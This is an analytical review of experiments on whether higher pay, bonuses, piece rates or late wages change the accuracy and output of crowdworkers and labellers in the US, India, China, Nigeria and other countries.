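Robertson and Yoon (2019), in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that higher pay clearly increased the number of correct answers. They gave the same ten questions to Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, paying one group of 250 people $0.50 each and another group of 250 $1.50 each. Four were maths problems, and six were logic questions that required careful reading but no calculation.

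Robertson and Yoon told people to expect about ten minutes' work, so the advertised rates were $3 and $9 an hour, below and above the going rate of roughly $6. Both groups took a little over six and a half minutes on average, which made the actual rates about $4.50 and $13.50 an hour.

The lower-paid group got 5.2 of the 10 questions right on average. After adjusting for age, gender, education and income, Robertson and Yoon estimated that the better-paid group got 0.75 more questions right. Most of the gain came from the logic questions, and the difference in mathematics was small enough that it could have been chance.

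Two more groups of 250 received a smaller base payment, $0.25 or $1.25, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Their base payments also differed by $1, so they provide a second test of the base rate. The table shows how many more correct answers the extra dollar brought in each comparison.

| Effect of $1 more in base pay | Logic (6 questions) | Mathematics (4 questions) | All 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
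| Without a bonus | +0.59 | +0.17 | +0.75 |
| With 10 cents per correct answer | +0.44 | +0.03 | +0.47 |

Both comparisons show a gain in logic and little or none in mathematics. Robertson and Yoon conclude that higher base pay makes people pay more attention but doesn't make them think harder. Much labelling is probably more like the logic questions. Someone who draws boxes around bicycles or compares two news stories rarely has to calculate anything, but can easily overlook a detail or misread an instruction.

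It is less certain that the higher rate made workers more attentive, because those paid $1.50 spent no more time on the questions than those paid $0.50. Robertson and Yoon take this to mean that time is a poor measure of effort, but a simpler explanation could also be that the higher rate attracted better readers.

Robertson and Yoon cannot rule this out, because they did not assign people to the groups at random. They posted the four versions on different days in December 2018 and stated the pay openly, since they also wanted to know how pay affects people's willingness to take a task. Nobody could take part twice. The $0.50 group came first and included more people with advanced degrees, which they argue should have favoured the low rate, so the true effect may be larger than their estimate. Their argument is fair for education and experience with academic studies, but someone who ignores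 a 50-cent task and accepts one for $1.50 may still differ in ways that a questionnaire doesn't record.

If pay did change how carefully people read, it may have done so by changing what they inferred about the buyer. Robertson and Yoon suggest that workers see generous pay as a sign of high standards and expect the buyer to reject poor answers. Workers may also hope the buyer is looking for people to hire again.

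### Who takes the job, and how hard they work

People who accept a low rate normally also work for it, so a buyer can't tell whether poor work comes from the kind of people the rate attracts or from the pay itself. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, separated the two effects by changing some people's pay after they had accepted a rate.

Herbst recruited 3,030 workers on the platform Prolific to type sentences for five minutes. Everyone received $1 for taking the job. A control group of 302 also earned a piece rate of 3 cents for each correctly typed sentence. The others could choose between this piece rate and a fixed sum, which Herbst set at random for each person between $0.10 and $1.75, equivalent to $1.20 to $21 an hour. After they chose but before they started typing, Herbst raised the fixed sum to $1.75 for a random selection of those who had accepted less.

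If two groups of workers accept 25 cents for a typing task, and one group learns just before starting that it will be paid $1.75 instead, any average difference in their typing is due to the raise, because both groups were willing to work for 25 cents. If a third group accepts an offer of $1.75 from the start, it earns the same as the group that got the raise, so any average difference between those two groups reflects the kind of person each offer attracts.

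The surprise raise had a small effect on output that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This agrees with the experiment in which Ho and colleagues gave workers an unexpected extra dollar, and it is evidence against the idea that people respond to generosity by working harder, at least in jobs this short.

Higher offers attracted faster typists. Among people who all ended up with $21 an hour, those who had accepted offers of $3 or less typed about 13 sentences correctly in the five minutes, compared with about 17 for those who had accepted $3.60 to $9.60 and about 18 for those who had accepted $10.80 or more. Fast typists could earn more on the piece rate, so they turned down the low offers. Herbst's estimates imply that doubling the offer raised the average output of those who accepted it by about 1.3 correct sentences, or nearly 7% of the overall average.

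Herbst also estimates that people who accepted a fixed sum produced less than they would have on the piece rate, by 8.7% of average output. The estimate was 6.4% in the previous version of the paper (Herbst, 2025). The estimated selection effect also grew, with a 10% higher offer now attracting an additional worker whose output is higher by 1.9% of the average, up from 1.6%. The conclusions are the same in both versions.

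There are three reasons to be careful in applying these results to labelling:

- **Speed counts as well as accuracy.** Workers typed 22 sentences on average and got 19.5 of them right, an accuracy of 88%. Under Herbst's measure, someone who types 24 sentences and gets 20 right does better than someone who types 18 without a mistake. Higher offers may therefore have attracted faster typists who were no more accurate.
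- **The alternative was a piece rate for the same task.** It paid good typists more, so they had a reason to refuse a low fixed sum. On a marketplace, accurate labellers may have no better-paid alternative.
- **Nobody was badly paid.** With the $1 that everyone received, even the lowest fixed offer came to $1.10 for five minutes, or $13.20 an hour. The raise shows what more money does for people who already earn a reasonable amount, and someone who goes from $2 to $4 an hour might react differently.

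The differences remained after Herbst accounted for age, gender, ethnicity, employment and the number of tasks a worker had completed, so a buyer can't pay little and pick the best workers from their profiles.

### Were the early rates too low to matter?

A common objection to the early results is that Mechanical Turk paid too little for differences in rates to matter. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* quotes Paolacci, Chandler and Ipeirotis, who wrote of workers on such low pay that "one may wonder if they take experiments seriously". If all the rates in an experiment are trivial, workers might treat them all the same, and the results would not show how a proper wage affects accuracy.

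Some rates were very low. Samimi and Ravana describe an experiment that paid 2 cents for a relevance judgement of about a minute, which is $1.20 an hour. Another experiment paid 4 cents to judge ten documents. Even at two documents a minute, the speed Samimi and Ravana assume for an expert, that comes to 48 cents an hour. By comparison, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers for the lowest rate they would accept, and the median answer was $12 an hour. Nearly two-thirds said they based their minimum on what they could earn elsewhere.

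The workers who sorted traffic photographs sorted more of them when the pay was higher, so they very likely noticed the differences in pay. Low pay alone therefore can't explain why accuracy stayed the same.

The studies also do not show the pattern the objection implies, in which higher pay starts to improve the work once rates are high enough. Robertson and Yoon found an improvement between two advertised rates that were both below the $12 minimum. When Herbst raised people's pay to $21 an hour, on top of the dollar they already had, the amount they typed did not increase. Kazai's positive results come from the same period of research as the 2-cent judgements. Differences in the tasks and in who accepted them fit these results better than the rates do.

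Studies that test only low rates can miss how pay affects who takes part. An experiment that compares $1 with $2 an hour can only include people willing to work for $2. It can't show what would happen if the buyer offered $15 and people who had ignored both rates applied. Such studies may therefore understate how much a large raise can improve the work, even if a small raise has no effect.

One worker in the 2023 survey said that "extremely high pay rates cause rushing", because people try to finish as many items as possible before others take them. Respondents also said that higher pay makes them put in more effort. Both claims are workers' own accounts and don't come from comparing their task answers at different rates. A buyer could remove this reason to rush by reserving a fixed number of items for each person.

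### Effects on speed, take-up, quantity and accuracy

A higher rate usually helps a buyer find workers faster, as Buhrmester and colleagues found with surveys. But Robertson and Yoon needed about 25 hours to fill the group paid $0.50 and 27 hours to fill the one paid $1.50. The $1.50 group may have filled more slowly because the 500 people from the first two groups could not take part again. Once people have started, better pay doesn't consistently change how fast they work. Potthast and colleagues found that pay affected completion time, while Robertson and Yoon's two groups took equally long.

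There is strong evidence that higher pay increases take-up. In Herbst's experiment, 21% of people accepted fixed offers of $3 an hour or less, compared with 74% for offers above $10. Herbst set the offers at random, so the difference is due to pay.

Higher pay increases the number of items people complete when they can do as many as they like and are paid for each, as with the traffic photographs, but it can't when everyone answers the same ten questions. Workers in Herbst's study had a fixed five minutes, and those paid a fixed sum earned nothing extra for typing more, so it is less surprising that the raise did not increase their output.

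Raising the rate had no effect on accuracy in Mason and Watts's experiments or in most survey studies, but Robertson and Yoon found that it improved accuracy on logic questions, and Kazai found the same for relevance judgements. In both cases where accuracy improved, some or all of the gain may have come from attracting better workers. A raise is therefore most likely to help a buyer who can't attract capable labellers at the current rate.

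Paying more can be an expensive way to get correct answers, even when it raises accuracy. At $0.50 a person, Robertson and Yoon paid about 10 cents for each correct answer. Raising pay to $1.50 produced 0.75 more correct answers per person, so each additional correct answer cost $1.33, or $1.86 with Amazon's 40% fee. For the price of one worker at $1.50, they could have hired three at $0.50 and compared their answers.

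## Does a higher rate raise quality in lower-wage countries?

Robertson and Yoon's lower rate, $3 an hour, is less than half the US federal minimum wage. In India it would have been more than ten times the legal minimum, which Mankar and colleagues put at $0.28 an hour. An experiment that compares $3 with $9 among Americans is therefore a poor guide to how a raise affects people who usually earn much less than either rate.

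Four experiments come closer to answering this question. They cover survey answers from India, words typed by freelancers who asked for no more than about $3 an hour, factory work in China and image labelling in Nigeria. Only the Nigerian experiment measured label accuracy, and it mainly compared workers who were paid late with workers who were paid on time.

### Survey answers from India

Many researchers had concluded, as Mason and Watts did, that pay affects how much work people do on Mechanical Turk but not how well they do it. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, objected that most of this research used rates below the minimum wage. They paid workers in India around the Indian minimum wage to answer surveys and compared the quality of their answers with the quality of answers from workers in the United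 States.

At the minimum wage of $0.28 an hour, a ten-minute survey would pay about 5 cents. Even such small sums could matter to the people who took part. Ross and colleagues estimated that nearly 27% of Indian workers on Mechanical Turk depended on the income for basic needs, compared with 14% of Americans.

Litman and colleagues found that pay directly affected the quality of the Indian answers. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review of studies on the platform, reports that answers became more consistent when the rate rose above the minimum wage. They became less consistent again when the rate was far above it. Pay made no significant difference among the Americans. Even at the best rate, the Indian answers were of lower quality than the American ones.

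According to the review, the differences in quality between the Indian pay rates were very small and may have been due to chance. So the drop at the highest rates isn't good evidence that the best rate is just above the minimum wage.

*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* cites the same work as evidence that pay doesn't matter, quoting Litman and colleagues as writing that "payment rates have virtually no detectable influence on data quality". The quotation probably describes earlier research, which they summarised in similar terms before reporting a different result for India.

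### What a consistent answer is

Questions about someone's character have no answer key, so Litman and colleagues developed the squared discrepancy procedure to detect inattentive people by comparing each person's answers with one another. Moss and Litman describe in *After the Bot Scare* how it works with a personality questionnaire. People rate statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), and some of the statements are opposites, such as "tends to be organized" and "tends to be disorganized".

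Someone who strongly agrees with one of these should strongly disagree with the other. To compare the two answers, the researcher turns the second one round by subtracting it from 6, takes the difference and squares it:

squared discrepancy = (first answer − (6 − second answer))²

| "Organized" | "Disorganized" | Second answer turned round | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
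| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 16 |

Squaring the differences makes one flat contradiction count as much as sixteen one-point slips. This is sensible because an attentive person may well waver between "agree" and "strongly agree" but rarely claims to be both very organised and very disorganised.

The full procedure gives each person a percentage score, which a simplified version with ten pairs can illustrate. The worst possible total discrepancy is 10 × 16 = 160, and the score is 100% minus the person's total as a share of 160. Someone who is off by one point on every pair has a total of 10 and scores 94%. Someone who clicks at random is off by an average of 4 points per pair, or 40 in all, and scores 75%. A score of 75% would be respectable in an exam, but here it may mean that the person did not read the questions. In simulations of the full procedure, about 95% of random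 answers scored below 84%.

Consistency is a weaker standard than accuracy. A labeller who mistakes every moped for a bicycle would answer "Is there a bicycle?" and "Is the picture free of bicycles?" consistently, but would be wrong about every picture that shows a moped and no bicycle. In the simplified version, a person who ticks 3 all the way down the page also gets a perfect consistency score.

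Low scores can come from limited English as well as carelessness. Moss and Litman used the procedure on Mechanical Turk workers who sent most of their work through servers that hid their location. More than half scored in the range typical of random answers. But most of them also failed a short test of basic English, and 89% called a pictured eggplant a "brinjal", the usual word in India. They took almost twice as long over the survey as other workers and answered easy questions sensibly, so many were probably trying but didn't understand the harder wording.

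These people received $2 for a survey advertised as 20 minutes long, or $6 an hour, which is very good pay by Indian standards. Moss and Litman did not vary the rate, and people who hide their location are not typical of Indian workers. Still, raising the rate to $8 an hour probably would not have helped someone who did not know the word "moody".

### $3, $4 and an unexpected dollar

Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016), in *When 3+1 > 4*, used a task with correct answers. They hired freelancers on oDesk to type the words shown in distorted pictures, like those websites use to block automated programs. From 17,482 data-entry workers who asked for about $2 to $3 an hour, they invited 540 at random to a four-hour job, and 266 accepted. They analysed 230 of these, leaving out 36 who worked more or less than four hours, mostly because of a technical fault.

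The workers' locations were not reported, but the requested rates and the workers' past earnings suggest that many were in lower-wage countries. The median worker with experience had averaged $1.52 an hour in earlier jobs, so even $3 an hour was about twice that.

One group accepted the job at $3 an hour and another at $4. A third accepted it at $3 and then learned, before starting, that the budget was bigger than expected and the job would pay $4. Everyone read that this was a one-time job.

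| Offer | Workers | Correct words in four hours | Share of entries correct | Pay per correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 an hour | 110 | 792 | 84.1% | 1.5 cents |
| $4 an hour | 62 | 792 | 84.5% | 2.0 cents |
| $3, then raised to $4 | 58 | 938 | 85.3% | 1.7 cents |

Workers hired at $4 typed no more correct words than those hired at $3. Those who got the surprise raise typed 146 more, a gain of nearly a fifth, and sustained it for the full four hours. Both figures are uncertain because the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval is 13 to 280 extra words for the surprise raise, and 114 fewer to 113 more for the agreed $4. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of the agreed $4 of up to about 14% in either direction.

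Accuracy hardly changed in any group, and about one entry in six was wrong at every rate. The differences were well within what chance would produce, and the confidence intervals are consistent with a gain of at most about 3 percentage points from the agreed $4 and 4 points from the surprise raise. Some of the pictures may have been too distorted to read, but workers also had little reason to slow down. Workers were asked in the invitation to enter as many correct words as possible in four hours, and mistakes did not affect their pay. A buyer who copied the surprise raise could expect more labels with about the same share of errors.

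It would also have cost more per label than the lower rate, because the raise added a third to the wage bill and less than a fifth to output. Among experienced workers whose earlier pay had been below the median, output was 54% higher in the group given the surprise raise than in the $3 group, which would more than cover the cost of the raise. That comparison covers 16 people who got the raise and 35 who did not, and the difference between low and high earners was not statistically significant.

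Gilchrist and colleagues offer two explanations for why the agreed $4 had no effect. People may treat whatever rate they agreed to as normal, so that only a departure from it feels like a gift. Or $3 may already have been generous enough to make both groups work harder than usual, so that a fourth dollar could not increase their effort further. The difference matters to a buyer who now pays the going rate. If the second explanation is right, going from $1.50 to $3 could have improved the work a good deal, but the experiment could not have shown this because nobody worked for $1.50.

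The higher offer also could not attract better workers in this experiment, because nearly everyone accepted $3. Of the experienced workers, 95% accepted, with almost no difference between the $3 and $4 rates.

The surprise raise produced a gain, whereas unexpected extra money made no clear difference in the experiments by Ho and colleagues and by Herbst. Those jobs were much shorter, and Herbst's workers were already earning at least $13 an hour. A third more pay for half a day's work may be a more noticeable gift to someone used to $1.52, but no one has tested this by giving both kinds of worker the same task.

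### A bonus and closer supervision in a Chinese car factory

In *Money or Monitoring*, Cai, Luo and Wang (2025) compared extra pay with closer supervision among new workers at an electric car maker in China. The workers' hourly wage came to about 3,400 yuan a month. About a third of the 328 successful applicants were told with their job offer that they would receive an extra 1,600 yuan after their first month. Some of the others received the same amount after their first month without being told in advance.

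Both bonuses led people to work more hours and made them less likely to quit, but neither improved their managers' ratings of them. The quit rate was lower partly because anyone who left before the end of December had to repay the bonus. A one-time bonus also differs from a higher hourly rate, which would have increased the pay for each additional hour.

Supervision had the opposite pattern. Inspectors already visited each workstation about eleven times a week. In *Money or Monitoring*, they visited randomly chosen stations one more time a week for six weeks and filled in a form rating every worker present. Managers then gave these workers better evaluations, but more of them quit, and replacing them cost the company more than the improvement was worth. A marketplace buyer who can replace a labeller the same day would lose less when workers quit. Cai and colleagues think the inspectors' feedback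 may have helped people work better, which the bonus could not do.

### Late wages for image labellers in Lagos

Musa and Sonnenstuhl (2025), in *Working Without Wages*, set up a company in Lagos to study what happens when employers pay late, which is common in Nigeria. They hired 600 people over two rounds to label images in person for several months. In their survey of 1,279 workers in the city, 30% had experienced delayed or unpaid wages. Only 19% of workers responded by leaving the job, and 1% went through legal channels.

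Each recruit received a letter with the terms of employment. Some letters guaranteed payment on time, some warned of a 10% to 50% chance that wages would not arrive in a given pay period, and some did not mention late payment. Musa and Sonnenstuhl then randomly chose which of the warned workers in the first round would be paid late.

Workers who were owed money labelled slightly more accurately. Their score on an accuracy index rose by 0.5%, and the number of tasks they completed without a mistake rose by 5.6%. Both differences were statistically significant. The second figure is larger because a small improvement on each image adds up over a whole task. If a task had ten images and a worker got each one right 95% of the time, 60% of tasks would be flawless. At 95.5% per image, 63% would be.

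The improvement came from workers with poor alternatives, who had the most to lose if the company let them go or never paid them. They did not retaliate by doing worse work on the images the company had marked as especially important, where they could have done the most damage, and their hours and attendance stayed about the same. These workers had known from the start that their pay might be late. People who had expected to be paid on time might have been angrier and worked less carefully.

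This fits the theory that people are careful when they have something to lose. In the earlier example, the job had to pay $1.20 an hour more than the labeller's alternative to make care worthwhile, and carelessness raised the risk of dismissal by 10 percentage points. If the company also owed the labeller $20 that would be lost on dismissal, carelessness would cost the labeller another $2 on average, and an extra $1.00 an hour would be enough. A raise similarly gives the labeller more to lose, in future wages. The Lagos experiment therefore gives some support to the prediction that higher pay can make labellers with poor alternatives more careful, provided the job lasts and they believe that careless work could end it. However, the effect on accuracy was small, and a debt that the employer may never pay is not the same as a higher wage.

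Late payment is also very costly for workers. Musa and Sonnenstuhl varied wage offers at random and estimated that people would give up about $15 in pay, more than the median weekly wage, for certainty.

### More people, but not better ones

Better terms attracted more people in both workplaces. In China, the promised bonus raised the share who accepted the job by 10.6 percentage points, from 68%. In Lagos, a letter guaranteeing payment on time raised acceptance by 11 percentage points among people who had not been looking for a job. The additional people did not appear more capable in either experiment. Chinese recruits who were promised the bonus had similar education, experience and interview scores to those who were not, and in Lagos the people attracted by the guarantee performed about as well as ordinary jobseekers.

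Herbst's higher offers attracted faster typists, but those typists could also earn more from the alternative, which paid a piece rate. People in Lagos who turned down a job were more likely to work for themselves, and skill at labelling images is of little use in work such as selling phones. Skilled labellers may have a better alternative where several labelling platforms compete for workers, but probably don't where there is only one.

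The Chinese experiment also could not show whether higher pay attracts better applicants, because the company mentioned the bonus only after interviewing and choosing the workers.

### Where the extra effort goes

Workers could change different things about their work in each experiment. A survey has a fixed number of questions, so respondents could respond to higher pay only by reading more carefully. The freelancers had four hours and unlimited text to type, and they typed more. Factory workers on an hourly wage worked more hours, while in Lagos, where hours hardly changed, the labels got slightly better. Labelling can resemble any of these jobs, depending on whether the buyer assigns a fixed batch, an unlimited supply of images or a shift.

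The starting wage also matters. Litman and colleagues compared rates around the legal minimum, where a few cents could affect whether workers thought a survey was worth reading properly. Gilchrist and colleagues started at twice what their workers usually earned, and found no improvement when the agreed rate was a dollar higher. These results would fit a threshold below which higher pay improves the work, because the rate feels like an insult or a waste of time, and above which it does little. Two experiments with different tasks can't establish such a threshold, and the Indian gains were small enough to be due to chance. If the threshold exists, it is a very different dollar rate in Ohio than in Bihar, so a buyer who pays everyone the same could be below it in Ohio and far above it in Bihar.

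The prospect of further work also differed. The freelancers knew they would never work for this buyer again, so fear of losing the job can't explain why the surprise raise made them type more. Gratitude is a more likely reason. The labellers in Lagos had months of work and unpaid wages at stake. On most marketplaces, a labeller's situation is between these two cases, with no promise of another batch but an approval rating to protect.

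In the car factory, the extra inspections raised the ratings, but a bonus worth almost half a month's pay did not. Inspectors could see a badly fitted part and tell the worker about it. A labeller in another country gets that kind of feedback only if the buyer checks some of the answers and sends back the results. Paying a higher rate does not provide that feedback.

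## Does extra money motivate people more in some countries than in others?

The survey experiment by Litman and colleagues suggests that pay matters more to workers in India than to workers in the United States. A larger set of experiments with a simple image-labelling task suggests the opposite. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024), in *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, asked people in six countries whether pictures showed a building. A piece rate led people to label many more pictures in the United States and the United Kingdom, but had a smaller effect in China, India, Mexico and South Africa. These results show how much work people did, not how accurate it was.

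### Ten images, then a choice

Participants saw pictures of plants, landscapes and buildings one at a time, for up to ten minutes. They all read that their answers would help train an image-classification algorithm. Everyone received a base payment, usually $1.30, for the first ten images. After every ten images, a screen asked whether they wanted to stop or continue, and they knew they would keep the base payment if they stopped.

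Some participants, chosen at random, also earned a piece rate of 5 cents for every ten images. The others received only the base payment, but most of them were given another reason to continue. Some read that many people had rated 160 images, some that they were competing with others, and some that the researchers would give the Red Cross 5 cents for every ten images. The table shows how many more images people rated with the piece rate than without it.

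| Richer country | Gain from the piece rate | Poorer country | Gain from the piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 109.5% | China | 19.9% |
| United States | 142.9% | Mexico | 41.6% |
| United States | 126.6% | South Africa | 66.7% |

Much of the difference comes from what people did without the extra money. Talhelm, Medvedev and Li (2025) report in *The Homo Economicus Model of Work Describes Men More than Women* that half of the Americans without a piece rate stopped right after the tenth image, compared with 14% of the Chinese and 8% of the Mexicans. The American average without a piece rate was therefore low, so adding one could easily double it.

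The gap looks smaller when measured in images. After adjusting for age, gender and education, Medvedev and colleagues estimate that the piece rate added 38 more images per person in the United Kingdom than in China. It added 14 more in the United States than in Mexico, and 8 more in the United States than in South Africa.

Suppose Americans rate 30 images without a piece rate and 73 with one, while Mexicans rate 70 without and 99 with. The piece rate then adds 43 images (143%) for Americans and 29 images (41%) for Mexicans, which is close to the reported results. But in this made-up example, the Mexicans do more work than the Americans with or without the piece rate. A buyer who saw only the percentages might think Mexican workers were hard to motivate.

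### Paying amounts that feel the same

Five cents buys more in Mexico than in the United States, so it might motivate Mexicans more. To find payments that meant the same to people in both countries, Medvedev and colleagues let separate participants try the task briefly, then asked them how much they would need to be paid to do all of it. They used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which gives people a reason to answer honestly.

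In the standard version, the person names an amount, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is at least that amount, the person does the task and receives the price. Otherwise, there is no task and no payment. People therefore do best by naming the lowest amount they would actually accept. Someone who needs $1.50 but asks for $2 would miss out on the job if the price were $1.75, and if they asked for only $1, they might have to do it for $1.20.

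By this measure, $1.30 in Mexico was worth as much to participants as $1.56 in the United States, and $1.30 in South Africa as much as $2.25. Medvedev and colleagues paid further groups of Americans these higher amounts and raised their piece rate to 6 and 9 cents. In these groups, the piece rate increased the number of images by 165.6% in the comparison with Mexico and by 155.2% in the comparison with South Africa, so the gap grew.

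The larger gap is unsurprising, because a higher piece rate gives workers a reason to rate an eleventh image and a higher base payment does not. The adjustment was therefore likely to make the American response to money look larger.

The amounts people asked for suggest that the value of time was not the main reason Americans stopped early. Americans asked for only 20% more than Mexicans to do the same task, so the outside options of these two groups were probably not very different. They asked for 73% more than South Africans, so if the value of time were the main cause, the gap in the response to money should have been larger with South Africa than with Mexico, but it was smaller. This comparison is imperfect because the South African experiment used competition and charity as its non-monetary incentives and the Mexican one did not.

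### One cent for twenty images

Medvedev and colleagues also tried a piece rate so low that it hardly mattered as income. Participants in India and the United States received $1 as base pay, and some could earn another 1 cent for every 20 images they rated, or 8 cents for 160 images. In the United States, people offered the piece rate rated 48.1% more images than people told that many others had rated 160. In India, the difference was only 1.6%.

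Purchasing power is a poor explanation for this difference, since 8 cents buys more in India. Americans may have taken the piece rate as a sign that the job was not finished after ten images. The Indian result is harder to interpret because no group in the experiment received only base pay. The cent and the message about other people may both have worked well in India, or neither may have had much effect.

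The two groups also came from different platforms. Medvedev and colleagues recruited the Indian workers on Mechanical Turk but moved the American part of the study to Prolific, because American workers on Mechanical Turk had told others in reviews that ten images were enough to get paid. Some of the early stopping in the United States may therefore come from workers who share tips on how to use their time.

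### The same task in Hindi and English

Medvedev and colleagues think the main cause is how people understand a job. They argue that people in the United States and the United Kingdom tend to see it as an exchange with fixed terms, so someone paid to rate ten images rates ten. People in the other four countries are more likely to see it as a relationship in which the employer expects more than the minimum and may later return the favour.

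To test this, they recruited 2,065 Indians who spoke both Hindi and English from a Facebook group for people preparing for competitive job exams, and randomly assigned each person to work in one of the two languages. Everyone received 150 rupees (about $2), and some earned another 5 rupees (about 7 cents) for every ten images. The piece rate raised the number of images people rated by 27.0% in Hindi and 51.8% in English, compared with the message about how many images others had rated. People who worked in English also agreed more strongly that they had done the task only for the money, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Six other questions about their motives and their view of the task showed no clear difference.

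This is the strongest evidence that something other than income matters, because the two groups were similar in age, came from the same place and had similar alternatives. It does not show that the English group adopted an American view of work. As Medvedev and colleagues point out, English in India is the language of higher education and is associated with status, so it may simply have made the task feel more professional. The participants were also mostly young men, with an average age of 25.

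The two figures also show how much the effect of money can vary within one country. In India, the gain with English instructions was larger than the gain in Mexico, while the gain with Hindi instructions was closer to the one in China. A buyer who measures how Indian labellers respond to a piece rate may get a different result after translating the instructions.

### Platform, age and fear of rejection

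Where participants were recruited could explain part of the gap between the United Kingdom and China. The British participants came from Prolific, where people go to earn money, while the Chinese participants came from social media and a university in Wuhan. But Medvedev and colleagues still found a gap when they compared the United States with Mexico and South Africa using only Prolific participants. The evidence from South Africa is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because at equal dollar pay the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 16 images.

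Age is harder to rule out. The average age was 40 in the United Kingdom and 23 in China. In the other two comparisons, the Americans averaged 37, the Mexicans 25 and the South Africans 28. The estimates adjust for age, but this works badly when few people in one group are as old as a typical member of the other. In any country, a 24-year-old student may have more patience for a dull task, or fewer other things to do, than an older person.

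The mix of men and women may matter too. Talhelm and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people on Mechanical Turk pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. Piece rates raised the number of presses by 24% among American men and 16% among American women. In India, the gains were 10% among men and 14% among women. The difference between the countries was therefore mostly among men. But fewer than 100 Indian women were in the groups with a piece rate, so this pattern may be due to chance.

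**Fear of rejection** might keep people working after the tenth image. Medvedev and colleagues worried that participants in poorer countries would expect a penalty for stopping, so they stated the rule clearly and checked that people understood it. But some participants may have understood the rule and still not trusted it. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing* reports on a survey by Fairwork, a research project on platform work. Of more than 750 workers in 100 countries, 31% had at some point not been paid for their work.

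A worker with that experience might rate another 50 images to protect the base payment. The worker may also doubt that the extra money will arrive. A promised 5 cents is worth only 3 to someone who sees a 60% chance of receiving it. Both reactions make money look less motivating. *The Money Advantage is Stronger in WEIRD Cultures* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) raises the doubt about payment and offers the language experiment as an answer. It is a good answer if people trusted the offer equally in both languages, which seems likely but is not certain.

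### Low wages, high wages and bonuses in a game

Davies and Fafchamps (2025), in *Material Incentives and Effort Choice*, studied the same question with a game about employment. They recruited people in the United States and India on Mechanical Turk, and others through Facebook in the United States, India and five African countries (Kenya, Malawi, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa). The player acting as employer offered a contract, and the player acting as worker accepted or refused it and then chose high or low effort. No pair played together twice, so workers had no reputation to protect.

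Each point in the game was worth 3 cents. A low fixed wage paid the worker 10 points and a high one 20. High effort cost the worker 5 points and earned the employer 30, so a selfish worker would choose low effort at either wage. A third contract paid the worker 20 points for high effort and 10 for low, so high effort left the worker with more points. The table shows the share of workers who accepted each contract and chose high effort.

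| Participants | Low fixed wage | High fixed wage | Higher wage only for high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Mechanical Turk | 20.0% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| India, Mechanical Turk | 49.4% | 57.5% | 61.8% |
| United States, Facebook | 20.4% | 45.0% | 59.2% |
| India, Facebook | 31.7% | 53.2% | 49.0% |
| Africa, Facebook | 39.8% | 49.7% | 58.6% |

The samples differ most at the low wage and much less when pay depends on effort. This resembles the building task, where Americans did less than Mexicans or Chinese unless they were paid for doing more. A higher fixed wage also had a larger effect on Americans. On Mechanical Turk, it raised the share choosing high effort by 17 percentage points among Americans and 8 points among Indians. On Facebook, the increase was 25 points in the United States and 10 in Africa. Indians recruited on Facebook were an exception, with a rise of 22 points,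 but there were only about 160 of them.

Davies and Fafchamps used the same dollar amounts everywhere because they thought it unethical to pay people less for living in a poorer country. Under a fixed wage, high effort cost the worker 15 cents. That amount is worth more in Malawi than in Ohio, yet people in the poorer countries were more willing to give it up. Differences in age, education, work experience and attitudes to incentives did not explain the gap between the regions.

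The game also gives some evidence on whether distrust makes extra pay less effective in poorer countries. In some rounds, employers could see how much effort the worker had chosen and then refuse to pay the higher wage. In these rounds, the share of workers choosing high effort fell by 16 percentage points among Americans on Mechanical Turk and by 12 among Indians there. On Facebook, it fell by 12.5 points in the United States and 15 in Africa, and hardly changed in India. Americans were about as sensitive as the others to the risk of being refused the higher wage. But everyone in the game knew about this risk, so the results don't show what people in each country expect from a real platform.

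Choosing "high effort" in a game is very different from checking a thousand photographs. About four in ten workers in most samples refused the contract or chose low effort even when high effort would have earned them more. Davies and Fafchamps cannot rule out that some of them were not paying attention. High effort also helped another participant, usually from the same country, whereas a labeller often works for a foreign company. Indian workers with American employers were more likely to choose high effort at the low wage than those with Indian employers, but the higher wage made less difference to them.

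### Did more images mean more correct labels?

In the building task, people earned the same piece rate for right and wrong answers, and the article by Medvedev and colleagues does not report how many answers were right. *Monetary and Psychological Incentives Across Cultures* (Medvedev, 2024) lists tables of correct entries for a later data-entry task in 40 countries, but none for the building images.

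So the ratings of the extra images may have been less accurate. Suppose someone rates 40 images with 98% accuracy, but rates 100 with 93% accuracy when paid a piece rate. The buyer gets about 54 more correct labels, but wrong labels rise from about 1 to 7. If the images are easy to collect, the buyer would be better off hiring more people to rate 40 each.

Two studies that measured performance in China found different effects of money. In the first, described by Talhelm and colleagues, some students in the United States and China received money for each correct answer in a maths test. The paid Americans got more questions right than the unpaid Americans, but payment made no such difference among the Chinese students, who may already have been trying as hard as they could. In the second, *A cross‑cultural comparison of intrinsic and extrinsic motivational drives for learning* (2024), Chinese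 and Dutch participants looked at partly hidden objects and later took a memory test. The chance of a reward improved the Chinese participants' memory more. Neither task was labelling, but the results show that extra money may have little effect on effort in one setting and a strong effect in another, even within the same country.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Chandler and Kapelner's *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012). They hired 2,471 people on Mechanical Turk, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to mark cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. All were offered the same pay, starting at 10 cents for the first image and falling by a cent with each further image until it reached 2 cents.

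Chandler and Kapelner told three groups of workers different things about the purpose of the task. Workers in the first group were told that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and were thanked for it. The second group was told only that they were marking "objects of interest". The third group was told the same, and also that nobody would keep their work. Each image had 90 cells, and the stricter measure of accuracy counted a cell only if the worker clicked within two pixels of its centre.

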